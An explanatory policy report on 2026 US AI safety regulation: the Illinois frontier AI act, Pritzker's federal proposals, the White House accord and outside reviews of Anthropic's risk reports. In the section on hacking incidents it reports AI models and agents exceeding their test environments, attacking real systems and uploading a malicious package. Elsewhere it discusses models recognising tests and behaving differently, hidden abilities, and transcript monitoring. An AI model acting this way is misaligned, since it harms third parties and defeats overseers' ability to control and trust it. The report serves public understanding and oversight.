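Deception is the only item on the list that a developer would have to report before anyone was harmed. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under this act until someone was hurt. From January 2029, the agency must give the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized information about incidents and suggested changes to the law.

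The act also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the authorities or a responsible manager about a violation or a substantial danger to the public, or use contracts to stop them from doing so. A large frontier developer must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally and update them every month on its investigation. It must also show the complaints to its directors and officers every quarter, except complaints that accuse them. The legislature also amended the state's general Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith.

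### The audit and the missing standards

Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements about risk. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the company can require the auditor to read them on the company's premises and take no copies. The auditor must report whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

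The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices." Trade groups objected that no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Veto Request*, written for NetChoice, Bos (2026) asked Pritzker to veto the whole bill or at least the audit clause. She pointed out that the bill contains no method for the audits or system for certifying auditors, and argued that companies could be fined for not meeting a requirement that nobody yet knew how to meet.

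Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wanted Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia had. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) explains that Virginia had told a state department to find out whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license and oversee auditors. Kudon said that no company in the United States was accredited to audit frontier models, according to Beecher Local's *AI safety regulations advance in Springfield, despite industry concern* (2026).

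Didech replied that lawmakers had looked into whether anyone could do the audits, and had found a growing number of small specialist firms as well as large international accounting firms with the necessary abilities. He also took the support of several AI companies as a sign that they could comply. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the industry's argument weak because the audits do not begin until 2028 and the requirement itself will encourage auditing expertise and standards to develop.

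These replies deal better with the shortage of auditors than with the lack of standards. A legal duty to buy audits will probably draw firms into the business, but two competent firms could still apply different tests to the same company. The act makes no state agency responsible for choosing between those tests. The House draft of June 2026 would have partly addressed this by having CAISI license the auditors. The NYU center suggests that the Illinois emergency agency publish nonbinding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

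The audit's limited purpose makes the problem smaller, because an auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised without deciding which tests are best. This works only if the promises are specific. The NYU center found vague ones in existing frameworks, such as "we may also solicit external expert input," which no auditor could find a company in breach of because it commits the company to nothing. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, called the law a huge step forward but wants outside evaluators to also judge the risks of the models themselves.

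### Enforcement and the size of the fines

Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking the main rules. Fines depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These fines apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the act sets no fine if they don't.

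Critics could argue that the fines are too small to deter anyone. A company with $600 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.6 million a day, so the largest possible first fine would be less than one day's revenue. The House draft would have allowed fines of up to $1 million a day, but the Illinois act does not specify whether each day of a continuing breach counts as a new violation. If the whole breach counts as one violation, a company could find it cheaper to pay the fine than to delay a valuable product.

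A violation could have consequences besides fines, however. A bad audit report would be public, although the company could redact sensitive parts. The act does not give injured people a new right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, told the senators in April that ordinary injury lawsuits were not enough for more powerful AI systems but were an essential basis for other laws. Cunningham's bill could have blocked such suits after the worst disasters.

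Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, welcomed SB 315 but called many of its requirements modest for a technology of AI's scale. He wondered whether laws like it would lead to stronger rules or make a low baseline permanent.

### When the duties begin

The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Dougherty gives the date as 1 January 2028, which is when the framework and audit duties start. The act's text sets no separate date for transparency reports or incident reports, so these should be due from the start of 2027. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also says most provisions take effect in 2027.

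Suppose a developer had $600 million in revenue in 2026 and releases a new frontier model in Illinois on 1 March 2027. It is a large frontier developer, and its main duties fall due as follows:

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| By 1 January 2027 | File a disclosure statement with the emergency agency, naming its major owners and contacts, and pay a share of the agency's costs |
| From 1 January 2027 | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger; send the agency summaries of internal-use risk assessments; provide an anonymous channel for employees |
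| By 1 March 2027 | Publish the transparency report for the new model |
| From 1 January 2028 | Publish and follow a frontier AI framework; hire an independent auditor every year |
| Within 30 days of receiving each audit report | Publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state |

The company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The agency can fine it $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

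The 2028 duties depend on the company's revenue in 2027. If that revenue fell to $450 million, the company would no longer be a large frontier developer and would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor. A developer that first crosses the threshold after the audit rule begins has 90 days before the rule applies to it. The act does not say when the first audit must be finished, so the public may see no audit reports until late 2028 or 2029.

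Starting in March 2027, the company's transparency report must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois does not require a framework until January 2028. The company will probably have one anyway, because California and New York require one.

### California, New York and a "de facto" national standard

Illinois took most of the act from two laws from late 2025, California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The thresholds for computing power and revenue are "materially identical" in all three states, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, traces the 72-hour deadline and the structure of the fines to New York's law, and most of the whistleblower rules to California's.

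The annual audit is the main addition. Illinois also requires large frontier developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. Under the act's interoperability provision, a federal standard could replace the state's rules only if it included audits.

Accounts differ on whether New York also requires an audit. Dougherty writes that it requires only one, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. According to the NYU center, New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. Wilson Sonsini describes the Illinois audit as the country's first, and so does Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both descriptions support the center's account.

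Supporters say the three laws together form a de facto national standard. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 40% of the US market for AI, although they have only about 20% of the population. The argument does not depend on the exact share because, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, developers will offer their most advanced models both in these states and in the rest of the country. People in Texas can also read a framework that a company publishes to satisfy Illinois, and a safety test carried out before release benefits users everywhere.

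OpenAI has made this idea part of its lobbying strategy. Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, calls it "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wants states to pass matching laws that Congress can later turn into a national one. He lists independent audits, safety frameworks and incident reports among the essential elements, but wants federal experts to do highly technical reviews of models. Anthropic also hoped that other states and the federal government would build on the Illinois law.

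The three laws have limits as a national standard. They require companies to disclose and manage their risks but do not set a safety level that models must meet. Only the attorneys general of the three states can enforce them. Only the Illinois act requires the audit, and Wilson Sonsini thinks that requirement may make the act more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the other two laws.

The three laws could also diverge. Kudon complained that Illinois had already broken the principle of "three states all following the same framework" by adding the audit. In Connecticut, Looney, Duff and Maroney (2026), all senior Democrats in the state Senate, urged their legislature to adopt stricter safety requirements for AI developers in 2027. Each new law could copy the existing ones or differ from them, and each difference strengthens the industry's case for a single federal law.

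Illinois lawmakers accepted the case for uniform rules within their own state. The act gives the state government exclusive power to regulate frontier models, so Chicago and other Illinois cities cannot pass stricter ordinances.

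## September 2026: Pritzker asks for national rules and the White House chooses a voluntary accord

By mid-September 2026, seven weeks before the midterm elections, AI had become a campaign issue for both parties, according to ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026). A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Several companies had disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Pritzker had told Congress in July to follow Illinois, and he now had a much larger audience.

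### A warning from inside Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, an AI safety researcher, left Anthropic in the week before 14 September. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). *Pritzker asks feds to regulate AI amid growing concern; Trump not convinced* (Reed, 2026) described the forecast as a potential end of civilization "in a decade," about six years later than Coxon wrote.

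Coxon was describing what people in the industry believed, and a former colleague, Evan Hubinger, agreed in public. Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, put the chance that AI could cause human extinction at more than 10 percent, according to *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026). Such an estimate is a personal judgment, but it carried political weight because it came from people who worked at a leading AI company.

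OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also raised safety concerns, saying the company would not go public in 2026 "given everything happening with safety." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down and that the largest companies should be free to coordinate with each other. Such coordination could otherwise get them into legal trouble, because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors to hold back their products.

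On 13 September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called for "decisive action now" to slow AI development. He cited the chief executives' statements and said AI would be a high priority when House Democrats met two days later.

Wimbish and Dayen wrote in the liberal magazine *The American Prospect* that the Democrats were panicking. They suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown for financial reasons, since both were spending money very fast. They compared coordination among the biggest companies to a cartel and asked why the government did not use existing laws. Their suspicion is a good reason not to let the companies write the terms of a slowdown, but the hacking incidents are real even if the companies have a financial motive for talking about safety.

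### Models that attacked real systems

AI companies test whether their models can hack, because a model that finds weaknesses in software could help criminals as well as defenders. These tests are supposed to use artificial targets, but in the summer of 2026 it emerged that models from several companies had attacked real targets.

Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September. Its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), explains that the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers get ready-made code. Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned, meaning it departed from what the company intended. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings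 were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In September, Google confirmed a similar case in which its Gemini model entered three companies' systems, *The Indian Express* reported.

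OpenAI's case looked worse as more details came out. On 11 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had attacked the software service RubyGems. That attack came two months before the agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. At the end of September, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

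### What Pritzker asked for

On 14 September, Pritzker responded to Coxon's warning by asking the federal government to stop AI and other big technology companies from lobbying against regulation, hold congressional hearings on AI safety, and adopt a coordinated plan for continuing development safely.

The lobbying ban would be the hardest to achieve. The First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and a law that barred only opponents of regulation from lobbying would almost certainly be challenged in court. It would also be hard to decide which lobbying counts as opposition. Anthropic, for example, had supported the Illinois act while asking for changes to it. Hearings would need no new law, but Republicans controlled the committees of both chambers until January.

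Six days later, in an interview on ABC's *This Week*, Pritzker called AI "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" and urged Congress to make federal rules a top priority. He also wanted international action, especially with US allies.

The comparison with nuclear weapons helps explain why Pritzker thought state laws were not enough. A dangerous model could harm people in Illinois even if its developer did no business there, and the state would have little power over that developer. But the comparison also makes his own law look mild, because no private company may decide for itself whether to build a nuclear weapon, while the Illinois act lets a developer choose how much risk is acceptable and release a model without anyone's permission.

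Pritzker wanted national rules in addition to state ones. "You can't do this state by state," he told ABC. A trade group that wanted Congress to displace state laws could have said that too, but Pritzker praised the Illinois act in the same interview, and in November he asked Congress not to override it.

### Were there "breakouts that they don't control"?

Pritzker accused the administration of letting AI "run rampant" and leaving industry leaders to regulate themselves. He called this a mistake, citing "breakouts that they don't control," and said "they" had shown no real interest in the problem.

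The disclosures largely support the claim about control, since the models reached real systems even though the companies had not meant them to attack outsiders. "Breakout" is a less accurate word for the Anthropic cases, because the company had left the internet connection open by mistake and the models did not have to defeat a barrier. Still, a better barrier would have solved only part of the problem, since the models carried on despite signs that their targets were real.

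Pritzker's claim about a lack of interest is weaker, partly because it is unclear whom he meant by "they." If he meant the companies, Anthropic is a poor example, because it disclosed its cases and published a critical assessment of its models' behavior. The report about ignored warnings at OpenAI fits the accusation better, although it appeared nine days after the interview. If he meant the administration, Trump had dismissed the warnings, but the accord he announced at the end of September addressed unintended hacking.

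The Illinois act would probably not have covered the four Anthropic cases, because it requires a developer to report a break-in at another company only if someone was hurt, the damage was catastrophic or the model had dangerously deceived its developer. Even after the reporting duties begin in January 2027, Illinois might learn of a similar case only if the company chose to disclose it or an employee reported a danger to the public.

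### The proposal to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go much further than Pritzker and ban superintelligence, a term researchers generally use for AI that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. Pritzker told ABC that he did not support a ban because it was "not going to happen," since "it's not like AI doesn't exist in the world already." He wanted to keep AI from getting out of control without shutting it down entirely.

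This is a better argument against banning AI in general than against banning superintelligence. Lawmakers can ban something before anyone has made it, as many countries have done with human cloning. The main argument for banning superintelligence is that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, and that a failure could be impossible to undo. If that is right, a yearly audit of whether a company followed its own safety plan is far too little.

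Pritzker's doubt about whether a ban could work is harder to answer. Developers could reach superintelligence through gradual improvements to ordinary models, so a law would have to set a limit and give someone a way to check that developers stay within it. A ban in one country would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue.

Some campaigners want an international agreement for this reason. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands such an agreement to slow AI down. Pritzker also wanted international action, but his emphasis on allies leaves open what to do about China, the rival the Trump administration worried about most.

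### The Illinois AI Cabinet

On 22 September, Pritzker signed Executive Order 2026-07, which created the Illinois AI Cabinet. In a press release that Miller published, the governor's office presented it as a response to the lack of federal action and the resignation of "yet another whistleblower" from the industry.

The cabinet's experts will advise the state on how to prepare for and respond to AI-related incidents, how to protect public property and infrastructure, and what further steps Illinois could take on AI safety. They will work with the state's technology, public health and emergency management agencies, according to *Pritzker assembling Illinois Artificial Intelligence Cabinet to assess possible AI threats* (Armentrout). Pritzker named no members when he signed the order but promised to name them "in the coming weeks." *Pritzker establishes AI cabinet amid calls for greater regulation*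 (Carson, 2026) lists safety plans for residents and infrastructure among the cabinet's main concerns.

The choice of agencies could help the cabinet carry out the Illinois act. Outside experts could help the emergency management agency interpret the technical reports developers will have to send it. They could also help it write the audit guidance the NYU center had suggested.

The cabinet also had political value for Pritzker. Armentrout noted that several possible 2028 presidential candidates were trying to present themselves as thoughtful authorities on AI. "Illinois won't wait," Pritzker said, as he again urged Congress and the White House to treat the risks as urgent.

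### Trump's "hoax" and the AI Force

Trump rejected the warnings, calling fears about AI a "hoax" and saying that "negative voices" were "bringing up things that won't happen," according to ABC News and Reed. His main concern was China. He said "whoever wins AI wins" and wanted the United States to keep its lead.

By 20 September, Trump had announced that he would form an "AI Force" to accelerate the industry's growth. Two weeks later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*), presumably the same body under a new name. Its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The other members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

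The new name came from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the federal government's vocabulary, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law.

The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of the term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). If Congress adopted such a definition, the wording could determine which systems a federal law covers and, if the law has a preemption clause, which state rules it displaces. The broad definition of AI in the 2025 moratorium would have had that effect.

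The new name also makes the argument about a ban harder to follow. Sanders used "superintelligence" to mean something much more powerful than ordinary AI, but the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including systems that millions of people already use.

### The accord

Also on 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six companies signed it:

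- Anthropic, represented by Dario Amodei
- Google, by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai
- Meta, by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg
- Nvidia, by its chief executive, Jensen Huang
- OpenAI, by its president, Greg Brockman
- xAI, by Elon Musk

The text is about a page long, with a second page for signatures. Its more descriptive title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

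The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each layer has some counterpart in the Illinois act, though often a loose one:

| Subject | White House accord | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Internal controls track a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as intended) during training and use, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical risks | The company publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risks and must follow it |
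| Internal checks | A team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | The company reviews its plan every year |
| Outside audit | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work | An independent auditor checks every year whether the company followed its plan and assesses its internal controls |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes problems | Directors and officers see employees' safety complaints every quarter |
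| Enforcement | None | The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

In some ways, the accord is more ambitious than the Illinois act. Under the accord, companies should make sure their models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, even if nobody gets hurt. This addresses the summer's incidents more directly than the Illinois reporting rules. The audit also seems broader, because an auditor who checks whether the controls work might find weaknesses in a plan that a company followed faithfully.

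But the public may never learn what the auditor finds, because none of the four layers requires publishing the results or telling a government about an incident. In Illinois, journalists, customers and competitors will be able to compare a company's published plan with its published audit results. Under the accord, they would have to rely on what the company chose to disclose.

The Illinois law and the accord also differ in which companies they cover. Every developer above the law's thresholds must comply with it, while the accord covers only the six companies that signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, did not sign.

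The accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding." No agency is responsible for checking compliance, and the accord sets no penalty for companies that drop out. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that falsely told customers it was following the accord. That enforcement would be indirect, and it would depend on an agency whose leaders share the administration's dislike of strict AI rules.

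The six companies must still obey state law, and the accord may help Illinois carry out its audits. The companies will meet regularly under the accord to set standards and best practices, which Illinois auditors might adopt because the state act names no standards of its own. The state would then be enforcing rules that the companies had largely written.

### The case for voluntary commitments

The administration's argument starts from competition with other countries. Its official AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes "a race to achieve global dominance in super intelligence." It argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. On the day of the accord, Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he expected to be more important than the Industrial Revolution.

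Trump also argued that the companies could manage the risks themselves. He praised their "tremendous self-policing," said the executives had much in common and compared the accord to a constitution. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang saw no conflict between safety and progress, saying that "safety is how trust is earned."

There is a reasonable practical case for starting with voluntary commitments. The companies can begin without waiting for Congress, change their methods quickly as models improve, and drop an early audit method that works badly without anyone having to amend a law. The accord also allows that Congress or regulators may later make the measures binding.

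The argument about a race is less convincing as a reason to avoid legal duties altogether, because it depends on how much a particular rule would slow American companies down. The administration had just asked those companies to accept outside audits and board oversight, so it evidently did not think these measures would make the country lose its lead. A law requiring the same measures would add paperwork and the risk of fines, but it would also apply to competitors that had not signed the accord.

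Self-policing is also weakest when safety is expensive, because a company that delays a model to fix a problem may lose customers to one that does not. Amodei's request for permission to coordinate a slowdown suggests he did not expect companies to slow down enough on their own. After signing the accord, he told reporters it was only "a start."

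## November 2026: what the Day One Agenda asks of Congress

Five weeks after six AI companies signed the White House accord, Pritzker asked Congress to require some of the same safety work. The request takes up very little of his 75-page Day One Agenda, which deals mainly with federal programs that Trump and the Republican Congress had cut.

### How Pritzker drew up and launched the agenda

The agenda grew out of a review of federal cuts that Pritzker had ordered from his deputy governors and state agencies, so many of the proposals highlighted in the State of Illinois press release begin with "restore," "repeal" or "reverse." These include restoring staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and repealing cuts to food aid and to Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. The food aid and Medicaid cuts came from H.R. 1, the 2025 budget law from which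 the Senate had removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The AI request is different because there was no federal AI safety law to restore.

Pritzker spent months on the plan and shared it first with NBC News, according to the NBC report that Miller quotes. He wanted Democrats to move as fast as Trump did in early 2025, when he issued many executive orders at the start of his term. Pritzker told NBC that he had left out some major issues, such as comprehensive immigration reform, because they would need longer discussions.

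Pritzker launched the agenda in Columbus Park, in Chicago's Austin neighborhood. The Works Progress Administration, a federal jobs program of the 1930s, had done work in the park, and his office presented it as a model of public investment. He said the agenda was "a practical road map for governing," not "a list of abstract goals or lofty demands" (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker pitches policy playbook for Democrat-controlled Congress*).

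Three points in the agenda concern digital policy, and one of them is about AI safety. If each counts as a separate proposal, digital policy makes up about 1.5% of the list and AI safety 0.5%.

The press release's request for "AI guardrails" is in a sentence that begins "In addition to these policy priorities," which suggests that AI was not among Pritzker's top priorities for the first weeks of the new Congress. AI may still be part of the plan, because the same sentence includes a higher minimum wage, which NBC listed among the plan's ideas.

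### The three digital proposals

WTTW News describes the proposals together as a "comprehensive federal digital protection framework" with three parts:

- **Privacy:** durable federal privacy laws.
- **AI safety:** federal requirements for AI risk assessment, testing and monitoring.
- **Data centers:** a requirement that they use energy and water efficiently.

Pritzker attached the condition that Congress should, in WTTW's summary, "build on state leadership and not override" the work of Illinois and other states. The words "not override" matter because Congress could build on the Illinois act by copying it into federal law and then stop Illinois from enforcing its own version. The condition also applies to privacy, where Illinois has a much older law to protect.

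### What risk assessment, testing and monitoring involve

The three duties overlap, but each deals with a different problem.

A *risk assessment* covers what serious harm a model could cause, how likely the harm is and whether the developer's protections are good enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is a long example. It examines the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting, the risks of AI automating research, and the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons. The company bases its argument about the first danger on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that its protections would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it already knows about.

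*Testing* provides some of the evidence. Developers put a model in a controlled situation and record what it does. Some tests measure ability, such as whether a model can find and exploit a software weakness. Others measure behavior, such as whether a model breaks a rule when doing so would help it finish a task. A good result is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently in real use. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own assessment and says such awareness may be more common than it believes.

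*Monitoring* means looking for problems while people, including the developer's own staff, are using a model. Anthropic describes automated checks that go through records of a model's work afterward. It also has measures that can prevent harm, such as isolating a model from other computer systems and reviewing its code changes.

The company's summer 2026 search for hacking incidents shows how hard monitoring is at this scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and found three incidents. The scan missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, and found that they contained a fourth incident, from January.

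Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. People could not have read so many records, so the result depends partly on how well one Claude model judges the behavior of others. Preparation for an outside review had also turned up an incident that the company's own search had missed.

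A federal law would have to turn these activities into duties that a court could enforce. As WTTW reports it, Pritzker's proposal leaves the main choices to Congress:

- **Which models?** The law could cover only frontier models or also ordinary software that helps decide who gets a loan. Checking loan software for bias takes different methods from checking whether a model could help someone make a virus.
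- **When would the duties begin?** A law that applied only from a model's release would miss its earlier use inside the company. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from a misaligned model less likely to come from outside use than from its own.
- **Who would do the testing?** Developers know their models best but have a financial interest in the result. Government testers would need staff, computing power and access to unreleased models.
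- **Which agency?** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluates models, but on a small budget. The Federal Trade Commission can take companies to court but does not specialize in testing frontier models.
- **What penalties?** Fines could have a fixed limit, as in Illinois, or rise with a company's revenue.
- **Could the government block a release?** The Food and Drug Administration can keep a new drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe and effective. Neither the Illinois act nor the House draft of June 2026 requires official approval for a model. Under a similar federal law, a developer whose model did badly in a test might still be free to release it.

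The last choice would make the most difference. Mandatory testing gives customers, courts and lawmakers useful information even if the government can't block a model, but the developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### What outside reviewers can find out

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of what a federal requirement for outside review could achieve. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment.

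Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This is much more useful than a pass-or-fail verdict. If the risk is low because the models have limited abilities, it could rise as the models improve, even if the company's safeguards stay just as good. A legislator who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this.

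The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. These led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader could not have discovered this from the published text.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could judge the company's reasoning but had little means of checking the facts behind it. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's feedback, none to the conclusions. But a company with a veto could keep a more damaging review from the public.

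METR had better access for its next review, which it published on 5 November, the day after Pritzker's launch. Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. This time Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

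Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The company and its reviewer therefore still disagreed about the evidence from existing models.

METR had been more critical earlier in the year. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported the company's claim of very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. No law required Anthropic to respond by changing its safeguards or withdrawing a model.

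An Illinois audit will be stronger than these reviews in one way, because the company will have to publish a summary and will have no veto. But the auditor will check only whether the company followed its plan, while METR asked whether the company was right about the danger. Pritzker's terms "risk assessment" and "testing" are broad enough for Congress to require reviewers to assess the danger too, though they might have to answer that nobody yet has the methods to be sure.

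### Privacy: the biometric law and the bills of 2026

Federal privacy law covers particular kinds of information, such as hospital medical records and data websites collect from young children. Congress has never passed a general privacy law for businesses. Pritzker presumably uses "durable" to mean a statute, which a new administration could not withdraw as it can an agency rule.

The most important Illinois precedent is the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of a person's eye, hand or face. Before a company collects any of these, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written consent. The company may not sell the data, and must destroy it once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

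The act has had a large effect because people can sue under it themselves. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a mother sued an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint for a season pass. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled that she did not have to show any harm beyond the violation. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle a suit over software that recognized faces in users' photos.

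The same feature made the law very expensive for some employers. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the court held that a company could commit a new violation each time a worker scanned a fingerprint. A worker who did this twice a day for 250 days would have 500 claims, worth $500,000 at the lower rate of $1,000 each. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 current and former workers. In August 2024, Pritzker signed an amendment that limits each person to one award for repeated scans of the same kind. At the lower rate, 9,500 workers would receive a total of $9.5 million.

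Private lawsuits are also a major point of dispute in federal privacy law. Companies took the Illinois act seriously because people could sue under it, and a federal statute that only government lawyers could enforce would lack that pressure. If Congress did allow private suits, it would need some limit like the one Illinois added after *White Castle*. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee approved 53 to 2 in 2022, would have displaced many state privacy laws but specifically exempted the Illinois biometric act. The full House never voted on the bill.

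On 24 June 2026, Pritzker signed a narrower Illinois privacy law, the Reproductive Health Records Privacy Act (Miller, 2026). Systems that exchange medical records must keep information about abortions separate from the rest of a patient's record. They must also block access to it from other states unless the patient consents or the access is for billing, technical support or quality checks. Patients can sue over violations, and the changes must be in place by July 2027.

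Illinois lawmakers also proposed general consumer privacy rules. Senator Laura Murphy's Senate Bill 340 would let people stop companies from selling their data or using it for targeted advertising. The bill was part of the package that the state Senate passed in May alongside the frontier-model bill. The Illinois Senate Democrats said it would also protect people from automated profiling that could affect loans, job applications or insurance rates. Companies could not sell the most sensitive data at all. Another bill in the package, Senate Bill 415, would let school districts use biometric data only for legitimate instructional purposes.

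SB 340 appears to have stalled in the House. The last action listed on the bill tracker BillTrack50, for what seems to be the same bill, is the addition of a co-sponsor on 30 May.

Other bills show how much the effect of a privacy law depends on its definitions and enforcement. Murphy's earlier version, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB2875* (2026), would have applied to companies that handle the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, not counting data used only to process a payment. The threshold was 25,000 consumers for companies that earn more than a quarter of their revenue from selling data. A small app that collected very sensitive information from 10,000 people would have been exempt. An Illinois House bill, *HB5221* (2026), included civil penalties and would have barred cities from passing their own privacy rules. Another Illinois proposal gave the attorney general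 sole power to enforce consumers' rights.

Illinois can therefore offer Congress a tested law on biometric data and a new one on some medical records. It apparently has only proposed bills on general consumer privacy, and they differ on questions that Congress would also have to settle.

### Data centers: Illinois had not passed its own bill

Data centers hold the computers that train and run AI models, as well as those behind many other online services. According to *Illinois*, a campaign page from the environmental group NRDC Action Fund, the state is the country's third-largest data center market, and data centers could account for more than 70% of the growth in its electricity demand by 2030. The page also cites a Union of Concerned Scientists estimate that this growth could cost Illinois consumers up to $37 billion through 2050, including health and climate costs as well as energy bills.

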